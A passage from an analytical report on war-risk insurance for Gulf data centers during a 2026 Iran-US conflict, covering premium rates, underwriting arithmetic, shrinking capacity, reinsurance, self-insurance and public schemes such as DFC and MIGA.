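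For the second half of the year, the only published figures are for ships. Shipowners pay for each transit of a dangerous area, so their rates cannot be compared directly with a yearly rate on a building, but both respond to the same war. Recamara reports that cover for a ship passing through Hormuz cost about 0.25% of the ship's value before the war, 10% at the peak and 3% to 8% in late June. Rates fell after the June agreement and rose again when three vessels were attacked in the first week of July (Insurance Business, *Hormuz war-risk rates face fresh pressure as Iran-US clashes resume*). In September, the cost of insuring a tanker that loaded at Saudi Arabia's main Red Sea port tripled within weeks (Saul 2026, *Saudi Oil Export Strategy Hits New Hurdle*). On 7 October, drones and missiles hit Saudi international airports and killed several people (Sellers 2026, *Multiple fatalities reported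 as drones, missiles hit Saudi international airports*).

| Date in 2026 | Cover for property on land, per year | Cover for ships, per transit |
|---|---|---|
| Before 28 February | 0.25%, or just under 1% for some energy projects | About 0.25% |
| 5 March | About 5% | Rising, as insurers cancel and requote |
| 2 April | 5%, or 6% to 8% of property value | Peak of about 10%, date unclear |
| Late June | Early signs of lower prices, no figure | 3% to 8% |
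| July | Upward pressure, no figure | Rising again after a dip |
| September and October | No figure | Tripled for tankers at the main Saudi Red Sea port |

Given the autumn attacks, land cover probably still costs several times its pre-war price. Public sources don't show whether a data center would get a quote above or below 5% in December. Even a private quote may not last long, as Lockton's *Political Violence & War Coverage* warns that prices can change between the first discussion and the buyer's decision.

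Ordinary commercial insurance in India, the Middle East and Africa became 16% cheaper over the year to the second quarter, the largest fall of any region, according to Marsh's *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Extend Decline in Q2 2026*. An owner might well have paid less for fire cover and many times more for war cover in the same month.

### How an underwriter builds the price

Underwriters rarely publish their war models, but the basic arithmetic is standard. They begin with expected claims, which for one site are the chance of a hit during the year multiplied by the share of the insured value that an average hit destroys. The premium also has to pay for expenses, mainly brokers' commission, staff and taxes. The last part is a charge for capital, the money that an insurer keeps available so that it can pay claims in a very bad year. The people who put up that money want a return on it.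 With the amounts above the line expressed as a share of the limit:

rate on line = (chance of a hit × share destroyed + capital charge) ÷ (1 − expenses as a share of the premium)

For example, suppose an underwriter thinks a site has a 5% chance of a hit in the coming year and that an average hit would destroy half of the insured value. Expected claims are then 2.5% of the limit. If the capital charge is 1.25% of the limit and expenses take a quarter of the premium, the rate on line is (2.5% + 1.25%) ÷ 0.75, or 5%.

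In this example, half the premium pays for expected claims. With the same split, a 5% rate on line implies a 2.5% yearly chance of a loss that uses up the full limit, or one such loss in 40 years. The pre-war rate of 0.25% implies one in 800 years. Nobody outside the insurer knows the true split. At the 5% rate, the implied yearly chance is 1.5% if expected claims take 30% of the premium and 3.5% if they take 70%.

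The 2026 losses allow a rough check. Peiser estimated that international insurers had $50 billion of war policies in force in the Middle East. A headline in Middle East Insurance Review's *Uncertainty prevails as Middle East conflict enters a third month* puts the region's exposure to war on land at $70 billion to $80 billion. Estimated claims of $2 billion to $3 billion would be 4% to 6% of the smaller total and about 2.5% to 4% of the larger. If insurers expected a war like that every two years, expected annual claims would be 1.25% to 3% of the limits. An estimate of 2.5% is near the top of that range. But refineries and hotels account for much of the exposure, and the claims estimate dates from before the July strikes.

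### Why correlated losses make cover expensive

War cover carries a large capital charge because one war can damage many insured sites. Suppose an insurer covers ten data centers for $100 million each, and each has a 2.5% chance of a full-limit loss in a year. Expected claims are $25 million a year whether the sites are hit separately or together.

If the losses are independent, as with kitchen fires in ten different cities, the chance of three or more in one year is about 0.16%. An insurer that can pay for two losses, or $200 million, can meet its claims in more than 99.5% of years. If the only danger is instead a single wave of missiles that destroys all ten sites, the chance of that is still 2.5%, but the insurer needs $1 billion. It has five times as much capital at stake for the same expected claims, and its owners will want a return on all of it.

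Gulf sites fall somewhere between these two cases, probably closer to the second than an underwriter would have assumed in February. An insurer that covers a Gulf site may also cover ships and aircraft in the region. Browne Jacobson describes this hidden accumulation across property, marine and aviation policies as the market's most significant blind spot. An insurer with little other business in the Gulf can therefore offer a lower price than a rival that already insures a lot there, even if they agree on the chance of a hit.

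### Only three of 233 data centers

Ma counted three of 233 Gulf data centers, or 1.3%, as affected in March, which suggests that Peiser's price of 5% is high. If 1.3% were the yearly chance of a full-limit loss and half of the premium went to claims, the right price would be 2.6%, about half of Peiser's. Some hits do much less damage than the limit, which would lower the price further.

But that share covers only the 39 days from the start of the war to the April ceasefire. Three hits in 39 days works out to about 12% a year, so 1.3% a year is right only if each year brings about six weeks of fighting at the March level. The fighting in 2026 lasted longer than that, with further exchanges in July, September and October, though not always at the same intensity. Jack Kennedy, who follows the region for S&P Global Market Intelligence, told S&P Global in June that reducing the risk of war over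 the coming year would depend on a long-term American-Iranian agreement, which he thought unlikely.

The number of hits also grew. The asset manager RBC GAM counted five confirmed attacks on Gulf data centers since the war began, though it is unclear whether that includes an American strike on one in Iran. Adding the two Bahrain sites damaged in July gives seven, or 3% of 233, if every attack hit a different building. Some buildings were almost certainly hit more than once, since Amazon's Bahrain sites came under attack several times. A second strike on a repaired building still produces a second insurance claim, and a site that Iran has hit once is probably more likely than its neighbors to be hit again.

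Some damage may have gone unreported. Bilal Bassiouni of the advisory firm Pangea-Risk thought Gulf states might under-report it to protect their reputation for safety, according to Dyson (2026), who covered the insurance market for S&P in March. Damage to a data center is hard to hide when banking apps fail across the country, but damage to a small one with few customers could go unnoticed.

Deliberate targeting is a bigger objection because it means the 233 sites face different levels of risk. Suppose, for illustration, that American cloud companies use 20 of them. If all three March hits fell on those 20, the hit rate was 15% for them and zero for the other 213. An insurer that charged everyone for a 1.3% risk would attract the American companies and lose the rest. Insurers saw something like this in March, when much of the new demand came from Western companies, which insurers considered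 more likely targets.

The other 213 could also be hit. Kennedy told Dyson that Iranian units were shifting to decentralized operations as their commanders came under attack, which made opportunistic strikes more likely. Iran had already hit hotels, airports and energy facilities. A local telecoms company's data center could be hit because it is next to one of those targets or because a crew mistakes it for an American one.

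Ma also argues that the price should be low because Gulf air defenses have shot down more than three times as many missiles and drones as Iran and its allies fired at Israel. That record is impressive, but it also shows how heavily Iran and its allies have fired on the Gulf. An underwriter has to allow for the defenders running short of interceptors in a long war.

The 5% quote is best read as a price for a mixed group of properties. The owner of a small data center with local customers, far from any base or port, has good reason to ask for a lower rate. For an American hyperscaler's building in Bahrain, a 15% yearly chance of a full-limit loss would imply a rate on line of 30%, if expected losses again make up half the premium. Few owners would buy at that price, and many insurers would rather decline than quote it.

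### The cost for a 100-megawatt site

Take a data center that can supply 100 megawatts to its servers and costs $1.2 billion to build, including power and cooling equipment but no chips. At the pre-war rate of 0.25%, war cover for the full value would have cost $3 million a year. At 5% it costs $60 million. That is $50 a month per kilowatt of server capacity, up from $2.50. At S&P's range of 6% to 8%, the monthly cost per kilowatt is $60 to $80.

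Landlords usually charge for data center space by the kilowatt, so the war premium can be compared with the rent. Rents for whole buildings in the Gulf are mostly private, so it is safer to calculate a rent from the building cost than to rely on a quoted average. A developer who needs a yearly income, after running costs, of 10% of the $1.2 billion building cost has to collect $120 million, or $100 per kilowatt per month. Full war cover at 5% would add $50 to that. The premium would equal a third of a market rent of $150, or a quarter of one of $200. Before the war, it would have been at most 2.5% of any of these rents.

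These figures assume that tenants rent the whole building. If they rent only 80 of the 100 megawatts, the war premium rises to $62.50 for each kilowatt that earns rent. The developer may also want to insure a year's rent of $120 million against a strike, which adds $6 million at a 5% rate. Many leases let the landlord pass insurance costs on to the tenant, who then has to decide whether a Gulf site is worth the extra money.

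Chips change the total much more than any of this. Suppose the servers for an AI data center of this size cost $3 billion.

| What the policy covers | Value | War premium at 0.25% | War premium at 5% | At 5%, per kilowatt per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power and cooling | $1.2 billion | $3 million | $60 million | $50 |
| Chips and servers | $3 billion | $7.5 million | $150 million | $125 |
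| Everything | $4.2 billion | $10.5 million | $210 million | $175 |

The chip owner may find its war premium easier to bear than the building owner does, even though it is larger. Servers that last five years lose $600 million of value a year, so a $150 million premium adds a quarter to that annual cost. A building that lasts 25 years loses only $48 million a year, so a $60 million premium more than doubles its annual cost. The chip owner can also ship some chips to another country if the danger grows and export rules allow it.

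The $60 million figure is a useful benchmark but not a real quote. By April, Peiser no longer thought anyone could arrange close to $1.2 billion of cover for a single data center. The calculation also applies his rate for a $100 million policy to a limit 12 times as large. This could overstate the price, because most strikes destroy only part of a site.

Suppose the 100-megawatt site has a 2.5% yearly chance of a strike, and a strike does $150 million of damage. A $100 million policy would pay its full limit, so expected claims are $2.5 million a year. A $1.2 billion policy would pay $150 million, for expected claims of $3.75 million a year. The second policy has 12 times the limit but only one and a half times the expected claims. If premiums only had to meet expected claims, an insurer could offer full cover for a small fraction of $60 million.

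An insurer would not go nearly that low, because it must be able to pay the whole $1.2 billion if a salvo of missiles destroys the site, and the capital charge grows with the limit. S&P's 6% to 8% for real estate does not indicate a discount for insuring the full value. Still, the owner of a large site has room to negotiate. An engineer's report showing that separate halls and power supplies would confine the damage from one hit should persuade the underwriter more than a general assurance that the region is calming down.

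### Why policies already in force kept their old price

A developer who bought a one-year political violence policy in January would normally have kept paying the January price through the March strikes. Peiser's $50 billion of cover consisted of such policies, which he said were locked in at lower premiums than insurers would charge in April. At a rate of 0.25%, that cover would earn $125 million a year, so claims of $2 billion to $3 billion would use up 16 to 24 years of premiums. Insurers had reason to raise the price, but they mostly had to wait for renewal to do so.

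Ship insurers could act at once. Owners usually buy war cover separately, often for a single voyage, and either side can cancel at seven days' notice, as Recamara explains in *War‑risk repricing gathers pace as Gulf tensions disrupt global insurance markets*. Insurers issued cancellation notices on 28 February, the day the war began, according to Middle East Insurance Review's *GCC* (2026). Gulf News' *Several insurers are bracing for losses from escalating Iran-US war* reports more notices on 5 March. Insurers canceled mainly to renegotiate the price, and in many cases they quickly reinstated the cover at a higher price and on stricter terms.

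The contracts differ because of what each owner can do after a cancellation notice. A captain told that cover will end in seven days can turn the ship around, or the shipowner can pay more for the voyage and charge the customer. Peiser pointed out that moving is "not an option with data centers". If an insurer could withdraw from a building a week after the shooting started, the owner would lose the cover just when they were likely to need it, so a lender would give it little weight.

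Not every land policy gives this protection. Morgan Lewis' *War Insurance in the Middle East* (2026), a law firm's note from late March, lists short-notice cancellations by insurers among the problems companies in the region face. Before relying on the old price, an owner should check whether the cancellation clause lets the insurer cancel for any reason or only if the premium goes unpaid.

The protection also ends when the policy expires. If one-year policies renewed evenly through the year, about three-quarters of those in force on 28 February would have come up for renewal by early December, and the last will do so by the end of February 2027. The renewal date made a large difference to the price an owner faced. For the 100-megawatt site, a policy that began on 1 January would have covered both the March and July strikes for $3 million, if the owner had managed to insure the full value.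 If the policy had instead ended on 31 March, the same cover would have cost $60 million.

After a large claim, an owner may have to pay the new rate before renewal to restore its cover. Many policies set one limit for the whole year, so a payout reduces the cover left for later strikes. If the owner of the 100-megawatt site had a $300 million limit and claimed $200 million in March, only $100 million would remain until renewal. Restoring the other $200 million at 5% would cost $10 million for a full year of cover, about 13 times the $750,000 the owner paid for the original $300 million at the pre-war rate.

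## Placing the cover when insurers will not take the whole site

A price of 5% helps an owner only if enough insurers will sell cover at that price. Before the war, a data center developer could buy up to $3 billion of war cover for a single property, Peiser told Hoffman. By 2 April, he estimated that Aon could arrange at most about $100 million. That is 8.3% of the value of the $1.2 billion site, and the owner would bear the risk on the other $1.1 billion.

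This 97% fall hurts a large project more than the rise in price. A developer might pass a higher war premium on to its tenants, but it can't buy cover that nobody offers. Peiser's $100 million figure is one broker's estimate from the fifth week of the war, and he qualified it with "probably". No broker seems to have published a newer maximum for a Gulf data center.

### How a broker builds a large limit

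No single insurer would have sold $3 billion of war cover on one building. A broker assembles a limit of that size from many smaller shares, often separately from the ordinary property insurance. *Conflict and geopolitical instability*, a note by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, calls this arrangement a "separate tower". A tower is a stack of layers of cover, each paying only after the one below it has run out.

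If an owner wants a $600 million limit, the broker might arrange a first layer of $100 million, a second of $200 million and a third of $300 million. If a strike does $250 million of damage, the first layer pays $100 million, the second pays $150 million and the third pays nothing. Insurers charge the most per dollar of limit for the first layer, because almost any strike reaches it.

To fill each layer, the broker then sends the site's location, value and construction details to a leading underwriter, who sets the price and wording. Other insurers take a percentage of the layer on the same terms. An insurer with 10% of the $200 million layer could lose up to $20 million. If the shares add up to only 60%, the owner can offer a higher price to attract more insurers, settle for a smaller limit, or bear 40% of any loss within the layer.

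A limit built this way can shrink very quickly. If 30 insurers each offer $100 million, the owner can buy $3 billion. If ten of them stop selling and the other 20 cut their offers to $5 million each, the total falls to $100 million. In this invented example, the withdrawals remove $1 billion of cover, and the smaller offers from the remaining insurers remove $1.9 billion. *Howden Re analysis points to aggregation risk from multi-country strikes* (Bolivar, 2026) describes a similar pattern among reinsurers in March, with higher prices, tighter terms and smaller shares but no broad withdrawal.

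### Why insurers cut their shares at the same time

Insurers usually cap the amount they could lose in one region. For example, an insurer with a Gulf cap of $500 million might have sold $400 million of cover there by February. If its managers lower the cap to $300 million after the first strikes, the insurer is $100 million over. It can't cancel most of its land policies, so it has to wait for some to expire before it sells anything new, even if the underwriter likes the next site and its price.

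Reinsurance can lower the cap further. Insurers buy much of their reinsurance through treaties, contracts that cover a whole portfolio of policies. According to Bolivar, Howden Re's analysts warned in March that strikes in several Gulf countries might count as one event and use up treaty limits sooner.

For example, suppose a treaty pays up to $200 million per event, after the insurer has paid the first $50 million. Strikes cost the insurer $250 million in each of the UAE, Bahrain and Qatar. If these are three events, and the treaty restores its limit after each one, the insurer bears $150 million. If they are one event, reinsurers pay $200 million of the $750 million total and the insurer bears $550 million. An insurer that doesn't know whether the strikes would count as one event or three under the treaty's wording has to plan for the larger loss.

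A broker can't always get the whole site covered by approaching different insurers. Gulf insurers sell many of the region's political violence policies and pass much of the risk to London, where the same group of reinsurers often covers several of them. Ten insurers in Dubai and Manama may therefore depend on one reinsurer's decision.

### How much cover was already in force

Two brokers have estimated the cover that the war put at risk. Peiser's estimate of $50 billion is for policies that international insurers, such as those at Lloyd's, had in force in the specialist war market. Guy Carpenter, Marsh's reinsurance broker, put potential exposure to war on land at $70 billion to $80 billion, according to Middle East Insurance Review's *Potential regional insurance exposure of war on land estimated at US$70-80bn* (2026).

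Guy Carpenter's larger figure may include policies from local insurers, which Peiser's description leaves out, but neither estimate comes with a breakdown. Both estimate what insurers could owe if the war destroyed everything they cover, which is far more than they are likely to pay.

Guy Carpenter estimates a further exposure of more than $45 billion for ships' hulls and about $35 billion for aircraft on the ground at eight of the region's largest airports, according to Business Insurance's *Middle East war risk exposure up to $80B* (2026). Land property brings the total to at least $150 billion, and one insurer may be exposed to all three.

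### Claims against premiums

The political violence insurance market is small compared with these exposures. In May, Howden Re estimated claims of $2 billion to $3 billion, which would use up between one and two years of the whole market's premiums. In its review of the 1 July renewals, Howden Re put yearly premiums at about $1.5 billion and thought claims could exceed $3 billion.

In the latest estimate, Marsh Re, called Guy Carpenter until September, puts losses at more than $2 billion against premiums of about $2.5 billion. It expects the first unprofitable year since the attacks of September 2001, according to Middle East Insurance Review's *Middle East losses push WTPV market toward first unprofitable year since 9/11* (2026).

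Marsh Re's comparison looks milder mainly because its premium figure is higher. Price rises since March may have increased the premium total, or the two brokers may count different policies. Even so, $2 billion of claims is 80% of $2.5 billion in premiums. If expenses take another 25% of premiums, insurers have lost money before they pay a claim from anywhere else.

Howden Re calls the war the costliest event this market has ever faced, but its chart of past events shows a larger loss, $3.5 billion, for the 2019 riots in Chile. The likely explanation is that ordinary property insurers, whose policies often cover riots, paid much of the Chilean loss. War exclusions in those policies leave specialist insurers to pay most of the Gulf losses.

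### What insurers have reported

Individual insurers have so far reported manageable losses. Howden Re's May review collects statements from the first months of the war. Later statements appear in Intelligent Insurer's *Hiscox reserves $60m to deal with Middle East conflict losses* (2026) and Hines's *Pelagos posts 91.5% combined ratio as Middle East losses double in Q3* (2026).

| Insurer | Period or date | Reported loss | What the figure includes |
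|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | First quarter | About €90 million | €60 million in specialty insurance, €30 million in reinsurance |
| QBE | January to April | About $60 million | Net claims from the conflict |
| Axis | First quarter | $15 million | Losses from the conflict |
| Everest | First quarter | $90 million | The war and several unrelated disasters |
| Hiscox | August | $60 million | $40 million in its London business, $20 million in reinsurance |
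| Pelagos | Third quarter | $116 million | The Middle East and the Black Sea |

These numbers can't be added up to check the market estimate, because some mix the war with other events and several include ships or aircraft. The four that cover only the Middle East conflict total roughly $250 million, or about a tenth of the estimated claims. The rest may be losses at insurers not on the list, or claims that had not yet been reported. Hannover Re, one of the largest reinsurers, had received very few notifications when it reported on the first quarter.

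Insurers seem to have cut their Gulf limits to avoid adding to a concentrated risk, not because they were short of money. Pelagos took a large war loss and still made money. Its claims and expenses came to 91.5% of premiums in the third quarter, even though its Middle East losses had doubled. According to Browne Jacobson, Lloyd's saw no need in the second quarter to ask its insurers to file the special report it uses after major losses.

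### Plenty of reinsurance, little of it for Gulf war

The reinsurance industry has more capital than it can easily use. *Record Global Reinsurance Capacity Turns Capital into Growth Ahead of 2027* (2026), from the trade site Beinsure, puts the total at $800 billion. A $3 billion war loss is less than 0.4% of that. Most of the capital supports cover for hurricanes, earthquakes and other natural disasters, and losses from these had been low in 2026 up to the autumn. *Low catastrophe losses drive Munich Re guidance raise ahead of soft renewal* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Munich Re raised its profit forecast for the year to €6.6 billion in October.

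Reinsurers commit more of this money to some risks than to others. They hold the same capital against a Florida hurricane and a Japanese earthquake because the two are very unlikely to happen together. A reinsurer that already covers Gulf refineries and hotels gets much less of this diversification benefit from adding a data center nearby. The war also hit a few specialist lines much harder than the rest of the industry, according to S&P's analysis in Asia Insurance Post.

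Insurers that already had reinsurance mostly kept it. About a quarter of the London market's marine, energy and terrorism reinsurance treaties came up for renewal on 1 April, and Howden Re found that reinsurers generally avoided broad new exclusions. An insurer could in theory arrange close to $1 billion of treaty cover for its largest portfolios at about the time Peiser could find only $100 million for one building. The treaty cover is spread over many risks in many places, whereas the $100 million would all be exposed at one site in a war zone.

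Underwriters were also short of time. By the summer renewal some reinsurers were receiving more than 50 submissions a day, and some would look only at firm orders, where the buyer had already committed to buy. Iran's target lists could change within 24 hours, according to Wajih Tabbara of Howden Re. A quote that took a week to prepare could therefore be out of date before the buyer saw it.

### Whether new capital reaches data centers

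High prices attracted new money within a few months. Hiscox launched a sidecar, a vehicle in which outside investors share the premiums and losses from a group of policies. According to Artemis, a news site that covers reinsurance capital, Hiscox's chief financial officer said the sidecar let the company write more Middle East business than it wanted on its own balance sheet, but he did not give the sidecar's size.

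Lancashire, another specialist insurer, sold more war and political violence cover from its existing capital. It had relatively little exposure in the Middle East, so it had more room under whatever cap it set. Mosaic expanded its cover for infrastructure and energy sites. ISA Solutions secured a $50 million political violence reinsurance facility, according to a headline in Middle East Insurance Review.

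The Fidelis Partnership, a Bermuda firm that underwrites on behalf of other insurers, launched a consortium on 1 June that can offer up to $345 million of war, terrorism and political violence cover per risk worldwide, but only $47.5 million per risk in the Middle East, as Royal Gazette's *Fidelis launches $345m war-risk consortium* (2026) reports. The consortium's limit for a site in the Middle East is therefore about a seventh of its limit elsewhere.

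The full $47.5 million would cover 4% of the $1.2 billion site. Adding it to Peiser's $100 million may count some of the money twice. Pelagos and several Lloyd's syndicates supply the consortium, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026), and a broker might already have approached them in April.

None of these firms has said publicly that its new capacity covers a Gulf data center. Fidelis launched a $250 million consortium for AI data center construction in 2025, so it knows this kind of building, but the consortium's published description does not mention war. Because many reinsurers were avoiding Western-linked sites in July, a small data center with a local owner and local customers probably has a better chance of getting some of the new capacity than an American hyperscaler's site in Bahrain.

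Insurers can typically offer $1 billion to $4 billion per risk for standalone terrorism cover, depending on location and accumulation, according to a Marsh figure in Insurance Business' *Middle East conflict puts terrorism insurance accumulation risk in the spotlight*. This figure could mislead a buyer because terrorism cover probably wouldn't pay for an Iranian strike, and the limit would be lower in a location like the Gulf.

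### The renewals due on 1 January 2027

Many reinsurance treaties renew on 1 January, and reports so far point to lower prices for ordinary property. Insurance Insider's *1.1 Renewals 2027* describes record capital among reinsurers and expected cuts of at least 10% in US property rates. A November headline there suggests that property cuts could reach 15%. In September, S&P's Johannes Bender expected the pressure on reinsurance prices to last through 2027 (Bender (2026), in *Viewpoint*).

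These forecasts are little guide to Gulf war cover, for which no January terms are public. Reinsurers that earn less from hurricane cover may look for better-paid risks such as war, and they could offer larger limits in 2027 if the fighting stops. But the attacks on Saudi airports in October gave them a reason to keep their Gulf caps low.

The reinsurance negotiations are also running late and are mostly about price, Sven Althoff of Hannover Re said on 25 November (Evans, 2026, *Reinsurance renewals running later than usual, focus remains largely on price*). An insurer that doesn't yet know what reinsurance it will have in January may be reluctant to promise a large Gulf limit in December. An owner whose policy ends on 31 December should start early and might ask the current insurers to extend it by a month.

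### Campuses that are too large to insure anywhere

A large data center may be hard to insure because of its value as well as the risk of war. In *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks*, S&P Global Ratings expects some campuses to reach $20 billion to $30 billion in insurable value, wherever they are. By comparison, very large bridges and tunnels need coverage limits of $5 billion to $10 billion. Some big insurers will now commit a few billion dollars to one data center, but S&P doesn't think any of them can insure a whole campus alone.

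Brokers have responded by arranging shared programs in advance. Aon expanded its data center program to $5 billion in July (Rosanes, 2026, *Aon expands data center insurance program to $5bn amid capacity crunch*). Even so, *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that up to half of a hyperscale campus's value may be uninsured.

The table compares a war limit with a $5 billion program for ordinary risks such as fire. The comparison assumes the buyer could get the full amount, which nobody guarantees for a Gulf site.

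| Largest limit | Share of a $1.2 billion site | Share of a $25 billion campus |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion, ordinary risks | All of it | 20% |
| $3 billion, war, before 28 February | All of it | 12% |
| $100 million, war, on 2 April | 8.3% | 0.4% |

The smaller site is short of cover only because of the war. If Gulf limits returned to their old level of $3 billion, its owner could again insure the full value, but the owner of a $25 billion campus would still have no war cover for 88% of it. At $1.2 billion per 100 megawatts, the buildings alone at the five-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus would cost $60 billion, and $3 billion would cover 5% of that.

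A developer can reduce the problem by spreading out the campus. Insurers care about how much one attack could destroy, so ten buildings several kilometers apart are easier to insure than ten that share a fence and a substation. Spreading them out costs more in land and cabling, and it protects less against a state that can fire at all ten, as AWS found with its zones. *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* (Rosanes, 2026) reports Howden's finding that data center risks, including war, cluster in ways that owners' separate insurance programs don't capture.

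### What the owner can still buy

The simplest choice is a partial limit. At a 5% annual rate, $100 million of cover costs $5 million a year and pays in full for any strike that does up to $100 million of damage. But the owner bears any damage above the limit, which would be $500 million if missiles destroyed half of the $1.2 billion site.

The owner needs an engineer's estimate of what one hit would destroy before choosing a limit. If one drone could do at most $80 million of damage, a $100 million limit would be enough for one hit, even though its share is only 8.3%. Many owners seem to lack such an estimate even for ordinary risks. The broker Willis warned in July that demand for cover was running ahead of any real measurement of the risk at many data centers (Rosanes (2026), in *Over-insured data centers are a growing problem, Willis says*).

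Two clauses can reduce what an owner recovers under a partial limit. The policy should state that it is first-loss cover, meaning that the owner has deliberately insured less than the full value. Otherwise the insurer may reduce each claim in proportion to the share of the value insured, and pay only $5 million on a $60 million loss. The owner should also check the attachment point, the amount of damage at which cover begins. Howden Re reported in the summer that insurers were raising attachment points. If cover starts at $25 million, the owner pays for all the damage from a strike that causes $20 million of it.

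A shorter policy is useful to an owner who expects prices to fall. Suppose six months of the $100 million cover costs 60% of the yearly price, or $3 million. If prices halve before the owner renews, the next six months cost $1.5 million, and the total of $4.5 million is $500,000 less than the yearly policy. If prices double, the total is $9 million. Insurers could also refuse to renew. A three-month policy bought on 20 April, with the ceasefire in place, would have run out on 20 July, between two hits on the Amazon site at Askar.

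An owner with several data centers can buy one limit that they all share. Suppose a developer has four Gulf sites, each with a 2.5% yearly chance of a loss of at least $100 million. Four separate $100 million policies would have expected claims of $10 million a year. If strikes on the sites are independent, the chance of at least one such loss is 9.6%, so a single shared limit of $100 million has expected claims of $9.6 million a year. Sharing the limit barely reduces expected claims, but the insurer needs capital for a loss of $100 million rather than $400 million.

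If one wave of missiles would hit all four sites, expected claims on the shared limit are only $2.5 million. Sharing should then save the most on premiums, but it also protects the owner least, because the $100 million limit is spread across four damaged sites. A shared limit is also harder to place at the moment. Howden Re found that single sites and small limits did much better in the summer than large programs with many locations. Sharing the limit with sites in Europe would avoid most of the risk of simultaneous damage, although insurers may cap the part that applies to the Gulf.

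Some insurers may offer a larger limit or a lower price if they can cancel at short notice, because this lets them reduce their accumulation quickly. If an insurer had sent notice on 28 February under a 30-day clause, the owner would have had cover for the strikes of 1 and 2 March but not for those in April or July. A seven-day clause would have ended the cover on 7 March. An owner who needs the insurance money to rebuild should probably accept a smaller limit in return for cover that the insurer can't cancel.

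The owner has to self-insure whatever it can't place with outside insurers. Large companies often do this through a captive, an insurer they own that covers only their risks. S&P expects hyperscalers to keep a significant share of their exposure in captives, partly because outside insurers find it hard to assess income lost during an outage. Delpuech (2026), also writing for S&P in *Viewpoint*, says that many extreme risks have already moved onto companies' own balance sheets.

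A captive does much less for a developer with one campus than for a company like Amazon. If that developer paid the captive $60 million a year, the price of full cover at a 5% rate, the captive would take 20 years to reach $1.2 billion, ignoring investment returns. With a 2.5% yearly chance of a strike, the chance of at least one in those 20 years is about 40%. If a severe strike came in the third year, the captive would hold $120 million, and the developer's shareholders and lenders would have to absorb the rest of the loss.

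## Using public insurers and state guarantees to fill the gap

An owner who can place only $100 million of war cover on a $1.2 billion site might ask a government to insure some of the rest. The largest public scheme created in response to the war, a $40 billion American facility, covers only ships. No government seems to have created an equivalent for Gulf buildings, so data center owners have to turn to older programs that insure foreign investments and exports. It is unclear whether any of these programs has insured a Gulf data center.

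| Public source | Who can use it | What it pays for after a strike | Main obstacle for a Gulf data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFC, the US development finance agency | Investors in eligible projects abroad | Damage to the investment, if the policy includes political violence | Tight limits on projects in rich countries |
| MIGA, the World Bank's guarantee agency | Cross-border investors and lenders | Lost assets and some lost income | Local developers using local money don't qualify |
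| Export credit agencies | Exporters and the banks that finance their sales | Missed loan payments | The owner still owes the debt |
| Saudi war risks pool | Shipowners, shippers and traders | Damage to ships and cargo | It leaves out buildings |

### American cover for investments

The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) lends to projects abroad, invests in them and sells political risk insurance, which can cover political violence, as Morgan Lewis notes. Until recently, American law largely kept DFC out of high-income countries, a group that includes all six Gulf monarchies under the World Bank's classification. Congress relaxed the rule in December 2025, when it renewed DFC's authority through 2031 and raised the total risk it may carry from $60 billion to $205 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

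DFC's chief executive must still certify to Congress in writing that a project in a high-income country meets the rules, according to PolicyRisk's *United States International Development Finance Corporation*, a summary of the statute. The Energy for Growth Hub, a think tank, says that all such projects together can use only 10% of DFC's ceiling, or $20.5 billion, and that DFC can put up at most 25% of a project's cost.

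If the 25% limit applies to insurance as well as loans, DFC could insure up to $300 million of the $1.2 billion site. For the $60 billion of buildings at the Abu Dhabi campus, the limit would be $15 billion, nearly three-quarters of DFC's combined allowance for all high-income countries.

DFC has the capacity to take on more risk. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress More Than Tripled the Credit Limit of an Agency* (2026), which draws on official accounts, puts its total exposure at $43.4 billion in fiscal 2025 and its insurance reserves at about $6.4 billion. DFC paid no insurance claims that year, but the year ended five months before the war. It is less clear whether DFC would want to support a Gulf data center. Congress asked it to favor telecommunications for two years from October 2025, according to CSIS's *What Does the Development Finance Corporation Reauthorization Mean for Energy?*, and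 a data center might qualify. However, the law also directs DFC to put poorer countries first.

### MIGA and the export credit agencies

The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), part of the World Bank Group, insures investors from one member country who put money into a developing member country. MIGA lists Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE as developing members, despite their wealth. A state-owned company can apply if it operates commercially. MIGA may insure a host country's own nationals only if their money comes from abroad. An Abu Dhabi developer could therefore seek cover for a data center in Bahrain, but not for one in the UAE that it funds with domestic money.

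A presentation by MIGA (2017) describes three kinds of war cover: for lost assets, temporary business interruption, and permanent loss of use. The cover applies to war, civil war and riot, and the buyer can add terrorism and sabotage. An owner with all of this cover would therefore have less reason to fear a dispute over who sent an unclaimed drone. But the loss has to be a "direct and immediate result" of the violence, which could exclude a data center that loses power because a drone hit a substation two kilometers away.

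MIGA's contracts commonly run for up to 15 years, and MIGA cannot cancel them unless the investor breaks the terms. That would be valuable to an owner whose private policy expires every year. MIGA also has some record of paying for war losses, since nine of the 11 claims listed in an undated MIGA presentation were for war and civil disturbance. But 11 claims from about a thousand projects is a small sample, and those losses may not resemble a missile strike on a billion-dollar building.

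MIGA's capacity also depends partly on the private market. MIGA reinsures almost 70% of its exposure, some of it with private companies, according to the World Bank's *A Major Guarantee Milestone*. If those companies have lowered their limits on Gulf exposure, MIGA may have to keep more of each risk or offer a smaller guarantee.

Export credit agencies are public bodies that help their own country's companies sell abroad, usually by guaranteeing the buyer's loan. Suppose a Gulf developer orders $200 million of cooling and power equipment from Germany, pays 15% in advance and borrows the other $170 million from a bank. If missiles then destroy the site and the developer stops paying, the German agency pays the bank, and the developer owes the agency instead. This cover can make a bank willing to lend, but it doesn't pay for rebuilding. It also suits German chillers better than American AI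 chips, because agencies usually want some of the value to be produced in their own country, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips.

### The $40 billion facility for ships

President Trump ordered DFC to insure Gulf shipping on 3 March, two days after Norway's Gard and other big marine insurers told clients they would cancel war cover, according to Al-Monitor's *Nine months into Iran war, why US Hormuz insurance plan is still idle* (2026). DFC announced $20 billion of reinsurance on 6 March and named the insurer Chubb as lead underwriter five days later. Travelers, Liberty Mutual, Berkshire Hathaway, AIG, Starr and CNA joined in early April. Maritime Professional's *DFC, Chubb Announce Additional Partners and Maritime Reinsurance Coverage* (2026) reports that they and Chubb added another $20 billion.

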